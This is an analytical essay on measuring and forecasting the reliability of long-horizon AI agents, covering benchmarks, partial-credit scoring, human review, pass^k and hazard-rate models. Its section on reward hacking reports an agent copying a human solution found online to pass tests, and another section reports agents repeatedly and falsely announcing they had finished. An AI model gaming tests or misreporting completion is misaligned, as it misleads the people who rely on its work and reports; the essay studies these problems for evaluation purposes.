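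Human time is also a poor measure of how hard the choices themselves are. A person might need five minutes to see that A and C clash in the four-job example and to pick the better one. The curve for Opus 4.6 predicts a success rate of about 95% on five-minute tasks. Yet in Proactivity-Gym, where the choices were easier than the one between A and C, agents attended to the urgent job in fewer than half of the runs. The comparison is rough because the models, scaffolds and scoring all differ, but it suggests that a choice that is quick for a person can still be hard for an agent.

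A builder could instead grade each choice by how many skilled people get it right. A clash that nine out of ten experienced managers resolve correctly is easier than one that only six resolve, even if both take them five minutes. For the hundred pairs of tasks in the earlier design, ten people could attempt each version, with nobody attempting both versions of a pair. At 20 minutes per attempt, that comes to about 670 hours, or $67,000 at $100 an hour. Timing four people on each of five 40-hour tasks would cost $80,000 at the same rate.

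## Scoring long work

Once an agent has worked on a 40-hour job, somebody has to decide how good the result is. If the job was to rewrite the lamp shop's website, a program can compare the new pages with the old ones. The lamp launch also produces a video, an announcement and answers to a retailer, and no simple program can tell whether those are any good. Benchmarks score long work in four main ways:

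| Method | What it costs | What it misses | How its errors show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final automatic check | Time to write the tests, then almost nothing per run | Useful but unfinished work, and any quality the tests don't cover | Experts reject work that passed |
| Partial credit for subtasks | More tests, and a decision about how much each part counts | Whether the finished parts are any use without the rest | Runs score well but produce nothing usable |
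| A model as judge | A few extra model calls per run | Faults that the judge doesn't recognise | Two judges disagree, or the judge disagrees with people |
| Human review | Expert time for every run | Problems that appear only when people use the work | Reviewers disagree with each other or with earlier decisions |

### Partial credit for unfinished runs

A developer learns least from a final check when most runs fail, which is common on long tasks. In July 2026, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. In one task the agent repairs a broken program for analysing climate data, and in another it plays chess against a very strong opponent. The average run lasted 89 of the 90 minutes allowed and used 9.8 million tokens.

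A program grades each part of a task from 0 to 1, and the task's score R is a weighted average:

R = (w1 × r1 + … + wK × rK) / (w1 + … + wK)

K is the number of parts, r is the score for a part, and w is its weight. The weights are equal unless the designer gives the final goal more weight. A run passes if R is at least 0.95.

The weights can greatly affect how agents compare. Suppose the lamp launch has five parts: the label, the product page, the video, the announcement and the answers to the retailer. One agent gets the label approved, opens the page and writes the announcement. Another does the video, the announcement and the answers, but the label is late, so the page stays closed. With equal weights both score 0.6, although only the first agent's company can sell lamps. If the page has a weight of 6 and each other part has a weight of 1, the first agent scores 0.8 and the second 0.3.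 Choosing weights therefore requires the same judgement about value as deciding which job to do first.

Grok 4.5 did best, passing 28.3% of the tasks, and the average across models was 6.4%. When the pass mark was a perfect score, those figures fell to 19.6% and 3.2%, and ten models passed no tasks. Partial credit separated many of the models that a pass mark would have tied. For example, Kimi K2.6 never reached the pass mark of 0.95, but five of its runs scored at least 0.75. Across all models, 90 runs scored between 0.75 and the pass mark, and 50 passed.

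Partial credit also showed how far the failed runs had got. In 79% of them, time ran out while the agent was still working. Most of these runs were far from finished, with average scores of 0.10 to 0.35 depending on the model. In another 19%, the agent stopped by itself, and 14 of those runs had already earned at least 0.75. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute these early stops to poor self-checking. However, seven models stopped on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87, so the task's instructions may not make the last requirements clear.

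#### Three hours instead of 90 minutes

At the time limit, an agent that needed ten more minutes looks the same as one that was stuck. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) doubled the limit to three hours and graded the work every 30 minutes. It also repaired faults in the original tasks and added 31 new ones. In October, GPT-6 Astra passed 48.1% of the 77 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 41.6%. Across all 15 models, about 17% of runs passed.

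GPT-5.6 Sol passed seven of the 46 tasks in the first version and 14 of 47 in the second, which kept the same 46 tasks and added one. The extra time and the repairs probably explain most of that improvement, though a change in the model's settings may have contributed. It would therefore be a mistake for a forecaster to plot both results on one chart and read the doubling as progress.

Thirty of the new tasks ask the agent to copy the behaviour of a scientific or engineering program that it can't see. The agent gets six examples, and the grader tests its copy on three hidden ones. Scores average 0.221 with pass-or-fail grading and 0.653 with partial credit. Li and colleagues conclude that pass-or-fail grading discards a lot of useful progress. But the size of the gap depends on how generously the designers reward the early stages, and a laboratory may have no use for a program that gets only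 most cases right.

The half-hourly grades are more informative than the gap. They show that 42% of the successes came after the first hour. A one-hour limit would have put Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 ninth instead of fourth, largely because it is slow, at 141 seconds per step, although it needs fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol to solve a task. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below an earlier score, so the agent had damaged its own work. Most of these runs were on games or puzzles.

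Agents also often wrongly believed that they had finished. GPT-6 Astra typically first announced that it was done after seven minutes, and on tasks it never solved, it made this announcement 24 times on average. Across all models, 92% of these announcements came in runs that never passed. The scaffold checks each announcement and lets the agent continue if it is wrong, so a false one does the agent very little harm. If the first announcement ended the run, as handing in a job often does at work, pass rates would probably be much lower.

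Partial credit makes a failed run more informative but doesn't reduce the cost of running the agent. Running GPT-6 Astra once on all 77 tasks cost about $30,600 at list prices, and agents spent 83% to 99% of their budgets on tasks they never solved.

### Work that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

All these scores depend on the tests, which can miss much of what makes work usable. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scores with a full review of the work. In August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agent passed the projects' own tests on 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions and found none that the projects could have accepted unchanged.

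Only four of the 15 solutions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original tasks took. Four is a very small sample, and even if half of all passing solutions were good enough, a sample that size would include none of them about one time in 16.

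METR (2026) ran a much larger comparison in March, this time with maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

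Maintainers don't always agree about what is acceptable, so METR also showed them 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved 68% of these. METR divided the models' approval rates by that figure, so an approval rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were still 24 percentage points below their test scores on average, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

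The review only approximated real work. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, which would make the models look worse, but METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. For that reason, METR doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of producing acceptable changes, and it expects better instructions to fix many of the problems.

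Forecasts depend on whether the gap between test scores and approval rates is growing. Approval rates rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4 points (standard error 12). The study is therefore good evidence that test scores were too high for these models, but it doesn't reliably show that usable work improves more slowly than test scores. It also includes no model newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

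Tests can also reject good solutions. OpenAI warns that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because their writers wanted to check one particular change and not every valid solution. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, across 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a good solution. People had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, so other benchmarks may have more.

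*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, July 2026) reviews 27 papers on 19 benchmarks. In one study, an agent's SWE-bench score fell from about 12.5% to 4% after researchers removed successes that came from leaked solutions or weak tests. In another, stronger tests changed between a quarter and two-fifths of the rankings. The review sorts agents' failures into six groups, from wrong tool calls to faulty measurement, and recommends reporting partial progress alongside success rates.

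Albayaydh and colleagues also suggest that better measurement accounts for part of the apparent improvement in agents. Their own example is evidence against this, because correcting the SWE-bench score lowered it, and stricter scoring would normally make progress look smaller. Many of the results they collect are also old, including GPT-4's score on TravelPlanner, so the review is more useful as a list of ways agents fail than as a description of current agents.

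#### Using reviewers to correct the tests

Human review of every run is rarely affordable. If each review took an hour and reviewers were paid $100 an hour, reviewing the 1,145 runs in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 would cost about $115,000, roughly twice as much as the runs themselves. It is cheaper to test every run automatically and have experts review a random sample of those that pass.

Suppose an agent passes 60% of its tasks and reviewers accept half of a sample of 100 passes. That acceptance rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the agent's rate of usable work is between 24% and 36%. The sample would cost $10,000. A builder would need a new sample for each important model, because the models fail in different ways. METR's maintainers found GPT-5's code noticeably worse in style and quality than the Claude models' code.

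A model could replace the reviewers at a much lower cost, but someone would first have to check its judgements against theirs. Model judges can disagree widely, as the two in Proactivity-Gym did. Even when two model judges agree, both might have missed the same fault.

### The messier half of METR's tasks

Even careful scoring can't reveal how an agent would handle difficulties that the tasks don't contain. In the paper that introduced time horizons, METR named five ways in which its tasks are easier than real work:

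- A program can score all of them.
- The agent never has to deal with other agents.
- Few tasks limit the agent's resources in a way that matters.
- A single mistake is rarely costly.
- The situation seldom changes unless the agent changes it.

The lamp launch is harder in almost all of these ways. The designer has only an hour a day, a wrong voltage on the form can make the company miss the launch date, and the laboratory and the retailer work to their own schedules.

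METR turned these differences into 16 yes-or-no factors, such as whether the agent can make an irreversible mistake, and scored each task of a minute or longer for "messiness". Agents did worse on the messier tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He argues that this should have been the main result, since METR itself says that messiness captures part of the difference between its tasks and hard real ones.

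METR didn't comment on the article before publication. Its paper does contain a partial answer, since agents improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors stood by the core results on METR's website but wrote that many people overstate the precision of the horizons and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

Witkin is right that we can learn too little about messy work from the published horizons. The messier half of the tasks is a better guide to what an agent can do in an ordinary office. But a forecast of when agents will be able to do such work depends as much on how fast horizons grow as on how long they are now. If messy work is three doublings behind tidy work and horizons for both double every 3.6 months, agents will manage messy tasks of a given length less than a year after tidy tasks of the same length.

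That calculation relies on messiness results for models released between 2019 and 2025, which don't show whether performance on the two halves has improved at the same rate since. The 30% figure also combines the effects of messiness and length, because an eight-hour task would be hard even if it were tidy. A program can score every task in the suite, so even the messier half contains no fully open-ended work.

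### Finding and rescoring reward hacking

Sometimes an agent passes the tests without doing the work. In one case from METR's 2025 comparison, the agent found the original human solution online. Anyone who looked only at the test results would have counted this as a success.

Designers can make gaming the score harder by hiding the tests and running the grader where the agent can't reach it. In the first Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the visible tests carry little weight and most of the score comes from hidden cases with different inputs, so an agent that only writes down the expected answers to the visible tests will score badly.

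Testers also read the records of successful runs to check whether the agent cheated by opening the answers or interfering with the grader. When METR found that an agent had copied a solution, it checked every other run on the same task and found several more cases. Partial credit makes cheating harder to find because an agent can earn points by cheating on one part and still fail the task overall. An audit of successful runs, like the one in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, could miss those points.

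Testers then have to decide how to count the affected runs. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 runs and cheated in ten of the 50:

| Treatment of the ten runs | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Count them as successes | 50% |
| Leave them out | 44% |
| Count them as failures | 40% |
| Fix the weakness and run them again | Between 40% and 50% |

METR left the affected runs out of its comparison. This is reasonable if the agent would have done about as well on those tasks without cheating, but it overstates the ability of an agent that cheats mainly when it can't do the work. Li and colleagues ran the tasks again, which gives the fairest estimate of what the agent can do. This requires more runs, and the new score no longer shows that the agent cheats when it has the chance. A benchmark should report the rate of cheating separately, because an employer would want to know it.

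### Lengthening a task until the agent fails

Even an accurate score may not show why an agent failed. One way to find out is to start with a task the agent can do and lengthen it one step at a time. If the agent passes one version and fails the next, the added step is the obvious place to look.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark built on this idea that covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. The researchers measure a task's length by the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so an agent's wasted steps don't make the task count as longer. They lengthen tasks either by inserting steps that no agent can skip, such as a permission check before changing a file, or by combining several short tasks into one.

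The tests used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, and produced more than 3,100 runs. (One chart in the paper labels what appear to be the same runs as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.) Success usually fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The robot tasks had the steepest fall:

| Length of robot task | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 93% | 96% |
| Second | 41% | 26% |
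| Third | 26% | 11% |
| Longest | 7% | 4% |

Independent mistakes can't easily explain a fall like that. If GPT-5-mini had a 93% chance of success on each short task and its mistakes were independent, its success rate would fall to 41% only after about 12 tasks in a row. Handling the tasks together must have made each one harder. However, the longer robot tasks combine shorter tasks that are largely unrelated, so they don't fully test long chains of dependent steps. The operating-system and database tasks, which were lengthened by adding steps, come closer to testing this.

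Wang and colleagues then had a model read each failed run and assign it to one of seven types of failure. Planning errors were the most common, at 95% of failures on the robot tasks and 37% on the operating-system tasks. The researchers conclude that agents need better ways of planning and remembering, and that larger models alone probably won't be enough.

These labels don't separate bad plans from bad execution. HORIZON's "planning error" includes both a wrong sequence of steps and a wrong action taken under a sound plan, such as a command with an incorrect setting. In the lamp launch, forgetting the laboratory's three days and entering the wrong voltage could both count as planning errors. The problem is worse in the robot tasks because the agent writes its whole plan before the arm moves and can't react to anything that happens afterwards, which helps explain why nearly every failure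 there looks like a planning failure.

The judge is also open to doubt, because the researchers compared it with people on only 40 failed runs. They measured agreement using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.84 between the judge and one human expert but only 0.61 between two human experts, so the judge may have learned one person's way of applying the labels. With 40 runs spread over seven types, some types must also have had very few examples.

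A builder could keep HORIZON's controlled steps without relying on its labels. In the shortest version of the lamp launch, the agent would receive an approved label and only have to open the product page. The next version would add the laboratory's three-day wait, and a third would add the designer's sign-off. A fourth would add the video, which would compete with the label for the designer's time. An agent that first fails when the laboratory's wait is added probably has trouble planning around delays, while one that fails only when the video is added probably has trouble setting priorities.

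The agent should also attempt the job at each length with a correct plan in its instructions, as in the three-way test suggested for plan-checking benchmarks. If it still fails, execution is at least part of the problem.

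## Working out reliability from success rates

Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of their attempts at a set of office tasks. The first has a 90% chance on every task. The second always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the other one. A benchmark that runs each task once can't tell them apart, but they behave very differently when they repeat the work:

| Result | First agent | Second agent |
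| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt succeeds | 90% | 90% |
| Eight attempts in a row succeed | 43% | 90% |
| At least one of two attempts succeeds | 99% | 90% |

The second row is pass^8. To calculate pass^k, a tester raises the agent's chance of success on each task to the power k, then averages over the N tasks:

pass^k = (p1^k + … + pN^k) / N

The third row is pass@2, where pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. It is easy to confuse with pass^k, but pass@k rises with more attempts while pass^k falls.

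If the lamp company gives its agent a different job every day, the average success rate is enough to predict how many jobs will fail, but pass^k is the better guide if the agent has to update the same stock list every morning. Retrying helps only with the first agent, and only if somebody notices the failure.

Real agents fall between two extremes, one where every task is equally hard for the agent and one where it always solves some tasks and never solves the others. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2024 result from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which GPT-4o solved 61% of retail tasks on one attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. The eight-attempt figure would have been 2% at the first extreme and 61% at the second.

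GPT-5 was closer to the second kind of agent on tasks near its time horizon. METR found that it always solved a third of these tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of solving each of the tasks with mixed results, its pass^8 across all the tasks would be about 33%. Applying the 50% average success rate to every task would instead predict 0.4%.

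GPT-5 would probably have failed some of the "always" tasks if METR had run them more times. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will succeed in all six runs more than half the time.

### Small mistakes over many steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without a mistake. To raise that chance to 90%, it needs to get each step right 99.9% of the time. For a 90% chance over 1,000 steps, it needs 99.99%.

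This calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves lasting damage, and the chance of finishing 100 steps successfully rises from 37% to 90%. Fixing 90% of mistakes improves reliability as much as making 90% fewer, as long as the agent has time for the repairs. Some mistakes can't be repaired. For example, if the agent sends the laboratory the wrong voltage and doesn't notice until Thursday, it is too late to save the launch.

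The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. If they come in clusters, an agent could still get 1% of all steps wrong on average but make no mistakes in about 90% of runs. This would happen if it misunderstood the job in one run out of ten and got a tenth of the steps wrong in that run.

Khanal and colleagues correctly show that correlation between errors makes the number of mistakes vary more between runs. They argue that correlated errors therefore make long runs fail more often than independent errors would, but if the average number of mistakes stays the same, more variation usually means that more runs have none. Long runs do fail more often if the error rate itself rises with length, which probably happened in HORIZON's robot tasks. Correlated errors are also harder to recover from, because an agent that has misunderstood the job may check its work against the same misunderstanding.

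Khanal and colleagues also recommend splitting long tasks into short ones, and estimate that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 80% to 93%, its rate on short tasks. But the whole job succeeds only if every part does. With four parts at 93% each, the job would succeed about 75% of the time, compared with 80% without splitting. Splitting helps when somebody checks each part and has the agent redo the failures. One retry per part would raise the job's success rate to about 98% if the second attempt were independent of the first. If the agent always fails at the same part, retrying it doesn't help.

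### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of compounding to METR's time horizons. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long the task takes a person. Its chance of success then halves over a fixed length of task, as a radioactive material halves over a fixed time:

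P = 0.5^(t / h)

P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model gives the horizon at any other success rate p as h × ln p / ln 0.5, where ln is the natural logarithm:

- The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon.
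- The 90% horizon is about a seventh.
- The 99% horizon is about a 70th.
- The 99.9% horizon is about a 700th.

Ord's main argument for the model was its simplicity. It needs one number per agent, while METR's logistic curve needs two, and judged by eye it fitted six agents about as well overall. He thought the fit hinted that agents fail at long tasks because these consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and because agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

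GPT-5 provides a simple test. In August 2025 METR gave it a horizon of 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, figures that tdko, a forum user, summarised at the time. A constant failure rate would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. The gap grows at higher success rates:

| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon on a logistic curve through both measured points |
| --- | --- | --- |
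| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 2 seconds |

One miss by a factor of less than two isn't decisive, given how uncertain the measured horizons are. The prediction was much closer for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. But it was further off for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, while the model predicts an 80% horizon of almost four hours.

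### When longer tasks fail less per minute

By then Ord had changed his mind. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how machines and patients fail. It adds one number, c, to his formula:

P = 0.5^((t / h)^c)

The failure rate is constant if c is 1 and falls as the task goes on if c is below 1. Every agent had a value below 1, typically around 0.6, which means the failure rate per minute drops by about a quarter each time the task doubles in length. For people, c was about 0.37. Newer models had lower failure rates than older ones at every task length, but their values of c were nearly the same.

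Suppose a person and an agent both have a 50% horizon of two hours. With these values, the agent succeeds at 82% of 15-minute tasks and the person at 73%. On 16-hour tasks the person does better, succeeding at 22% compared with the agent's 9%. With a constant failure rate, both would succeed at less than 1% of the 16-hour tasks.

This pattern may mean that people are better at recovering from mistakes, but Ord pointed out in his first paper that a mix of easier and harder tasks can also produce it. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes for some agent and the other half have a half-life of eight hours, with a constant failure rate in each group. The agent succeeds at 73% of 30-minute tasks. If the failure rate on those tasks applied throughout, it would succeed at fewer than 1% of eight-hour tasks, but it actually succeeds at 25%, nearly all from the easier group. The average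 failure rate falls as tasks get longer, even though the agent never recovers from a mistake.

A mixture is quite likely, because GPT-5's success rate on tasks of similar length ranged from 0% to 100%. The human curve also combines people of different ability. METR's data can be used to compare short tasks with long ones, but they don't show when a run went wrong, so they can't answer the question. A builder could answer it by logging when the agent first made a mistake it never repaired in each run, then comparing how often such mistakes occur in the first hour and in the fifth.

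#### How long is a 99% horizon?

The reanalysis made estimates of very high reliability more uncertain, and Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". A Weibull curve through GPT-5's two measured points puts its 99% horizon at 14 seconds, about half the logistic curve's estimate. Fitting both curves to all the data can give a far larger gap, and in one of Ord's examples the Weibull horizon is only a 20th as long. The logistic curve fits slightly better, but Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible.

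For Opus 4.6, METR's published results imply a 99% horizon of about eight seconds on a Weibull curve, 19 seconds on the usual logistic curve, and two minutes on a logistic curve with the same slope for every model. The 19-second estimate is shorter than GPT-5's 30 seconds, even though Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon five times as long. This is probably because a few failures on easy tasks flattened the curve for Opus 4.6, not because it is less reliable on short tasks.

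Some of those failures might never go away. METR tried a version of the curve that caps predicted success at 99.5%, citing research that people fail at trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 attempts. On that curve, no task is short enough to have a 99.9% success rate, so there is no 99.9% horizon. A company that needs 99.9% reliability probably doesn't get it from one unaided employee either, and relies on a second person to check the work.

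Even the 80% horizon is uncertain. For recent models, fitting a different reasonable curve from those METR tried could double it. Errors in the human times can also make it too short. If a task labelled as 20 minutes really takes a person three hours, agents will fail it, and their success rate on 20-minute tasks will look too low. METR guesses that correcting such errors would lengthen 80% horizons by about 20%, but can't rule out anything from zero to 50%.

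*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical critique, argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. If an agent succeeds 99%, 80% and 5% of the time on three tasks of the same length, it has an 80% chance on the middle one but a 61% chance on one picked at random. Users usually care about their chance on a random task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the critique estimates an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes on random ones, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

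METR's staff replied that their curve already reflects the mixture, because they fit it to every attempt at every task. The critique's author conceded that METR doesn't measure success on average-difficulty tasks, but didn't withdraw the lower estimates. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that the critique's author had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. That seems plausible, since most of the longest tasks have only estimated times. Still, careful people using much the same data disagree about the 80% horizon by a factor of about 20, and every agent in the data solves some tasks 80% of the time.

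### What it takes to prove 99%

Measuring high reliability directly avoids these arguments, but it takes many tasks. An agent with failure rate q has a (1 − q)^n chance of passing all of n independent tasks. If a tester sees no failures, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any q that would make this chance less than 5%. The largest remaining q is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. To show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester therefore needs about 300 tasks without a failure.

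Each failure adds to the number of tasks required:

| Success rate to be shown | Tasks needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | About 6,300 |

Three hundred tasks is a minimum. An agent that succeeds exactly 99% of the time will pass all 300 only about once in 20 tries, so the test would nearly always fail to show that the agent is 99% reliable. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance of passing them all. In practice, a test of this size can certify 99% reliability only for agents that are considerably better than that.

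Repeating the same tasks reveals little more about an agent's failure rate, because the agent usually gets the same result each time. If it completes 50 tasks with no failures, its failure rate could still be about 6%, even if it attempted each task six times. To estimate the failure rate, a builder should therefore run each task once instead of six times. At $1,000 a run, this would cut the cost of 300 tasks from $1.8 million to $300,000.

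The tasks also need to reflect the variety of the work. Success on three hundred product pages for bicycle lamps could show that an agent is reliable at product pages, but not that it can handle a change to a laboratory's form.

Faulty tasks are an even bigger problem. If 2% of the tasks are impossible, a perfect agent scores 98%, so no agent can have a 99% horizon. Removing tasks after strong agents fail them makes agents look more reliable than they are, because some of those tasks will be valid. Having people solve every task before any agent attempts it avoids both problems but costs more.

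METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because of these difficulties, and because the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. It expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. This is a reasonable first guess, but the two trends aren't independent evidence, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve for each model. We also couldn't work out from a shared growth rate whether today's 99% horizon is eight seconds or two minutes.

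Tests of planning and prioritisation are much smaller than this. An agent with a perfect record on the ten scenarios in Proactivity-Gym could still fail as much as 26% of the time on similar ones. Qwen 3.7 Max avoided bankruptcy in all three of its CEO-Bench runs, but its chance of going bankrupt could still be as high as 63%. (These figures use the exact formula because 3/n is too rough for such small samples.) Even with no failures, the hundred pairs of competing jobs in the earlier design could only show that the failure rate is below 3%. Tripling the number of pairs would bring the cost of expert time for estimating the jobs' values to about $60,000, much less than the cost of 300 long tasks.

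### Success rates from five minutes to two hours

*Beyond pass@1* is one of the few studies that repeats tasks at several lengths. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, divided equally between four length ranges and between software, web research and document processing. Each model attempted every task three times in each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 runs in all. These are the success rates in the simpler scaffold:

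| Human time | Average of ten models | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 5 minutes | 76% | 93% | 75% | 76% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 60% | 93% | 44% | 47% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 51% | 85% | 37% | 22% |
| 2 hours or more | 52% | 80% | 55% | 34% |

Despite the paper's title, its results tables give average success per attempt, not pass^3. They still show that success on short tasks is a poor predictor of success on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were practically tied on the shortest tasks but 20 percentage points apart on the longest. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score on the shortest tasks, 95%, but fell to 67% on the longest.

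Khanal and colleagues' figures mostly contradict their conclusion that success falls faster than independent errors would predict. They treat the third range as four times as long as the first, so a constant failure rate would predict a success rate equal to the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models did better than that. The real difference in human time is more than fourfold, so a constant failure rate would actually predict an even steeper decline. The results fit Ord's later view better than his earlier one.

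The kind of work mattered more than its length. With partial credit, average scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest time range to 0.44 in the longest, while those on document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same length. An agent has fewer chances to go wrong in eight steps than in 25, so a reliability forecast should probably consider the number of steps an agent needs as well as the time a person would take.

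Many of the failures came early. GLM-4.5 Air ended its run before completing the first part in 1% of attempts at the shortest tasks and 25% of attempts at the longest. Khanal and colleagues see this as a sign of correlated errors, but the first part of a long task may simply be harder. Adding a notepad that the agent could write to and reread lowered the scores of six models on the longer tasks and made little difference to the other four.

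One of the paper's recommendations could mislead a buyer. The paper measures how much more results vary on long tasks than on short ones, finds that the strongest models have the largest increase, and advises choosing models with high success rates and a large increase. But a model that succeeded every time at every length would be a better choice, and it would show no increase. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p × (1 − p), where p is the success rate, and is largest when p is 50%. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 94% on the shorter tasks to 83% on the longer ones, which by itself implies a 2.4-fold rise in variance, close to the measured rise of 2.6.

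The study tested only open-weight models, which newer models have since overtaken. Three runs per task are also too few to reveal much about rare failures, which become more important as agents improve.

### What easy questions can tell us

Rare failures are easier to study on questions that strong models nearly always get right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but their average score was 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and variants.

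The stricter measure separates models that would look nearly equal on a benchmark that counts only an agent's best attempt. In a comparison of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, every model solved at least 98.5% of the families when one success in several tries was enough, but scores ranged from 19% to 92% when the answers had to be consistently right.

The 2% to 4% of wrong answers isn't an error rate for easy work in general, because Kelly and colleagues didn't sample everyday work. They picked questions that are easy to explain and solve, and on which a strong model's failure would be surprising. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. An agent that has to read photographs and screens will face such problems constantly, though they may be rare in work that is mainly code.

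Suppose an agent misreads 3% of images, and a job requires it to read 100 of them. If every misreading ruined the job, the agent would succeed about 5% of the time. The real success rate depends on how many of the misreadings matter and how many the agent catches. *Humanity's First Exam* can't measure either, because no later step depends on an answer. Easy questions also don't test planning or prioritisation, so an agent that reads every battery label correctly could still send the form to the laboratory two days late.

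A builder could connect the two kinds of test by including the same easy question in both. The agent would first read the voltage from a photograph of the lamp's battery as a separate question, and later as one step of the launch, while also dealing with the designer, the video and the retailer. If it misread 1% of photographs on their own and 5% during the launch, the longer job would have made it less accurate. Comparing its readings with the forms it finally sent would show how many mistakes it caught. Estimating a 1% rate takes hundreds of photographs, but the separate questions cost almost nothing to run, and one long job could include dozens of photographs.

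## Forecasting a date from the scores

Forecasters usually turn benchmark scores into a date in four steps:

1. Choose a measure, such as METR's time horizon.
2. Fit a trend to it. For time horizons, this means estimating how long they take to double.
3. Decide what level would count as reliable open-ended work.
4. Calculate when the trend will reach that level.

If the best agents have a horizon of h, the job needs a horizon of H, and horizons double every d months, the wait is:

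months = d × log2(H / h)

If the best agents have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, which is about what METR's November results imply, a work-month of 167 hours is 2.1 doublings away and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 5.6. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, down from about seven months in its first estimate, in 2025.

A forecast for 80% success also requires the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon. If that ratio holds, today's best agents have an 80% horizon of four hours, and reaching 80% success on tasks of any given length takes 3.3 more doublings of the horizon than reaching 50%.

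| Required horizon | Wait if horizons double every 3.6 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work-month at 50% | 7 months | 14 months |
| Work-month at 80% | 19 months | 38 months |
| Work-year at 50% | 20 months | 40 months |
| Work-year at 80% | 32 months | 63 months |

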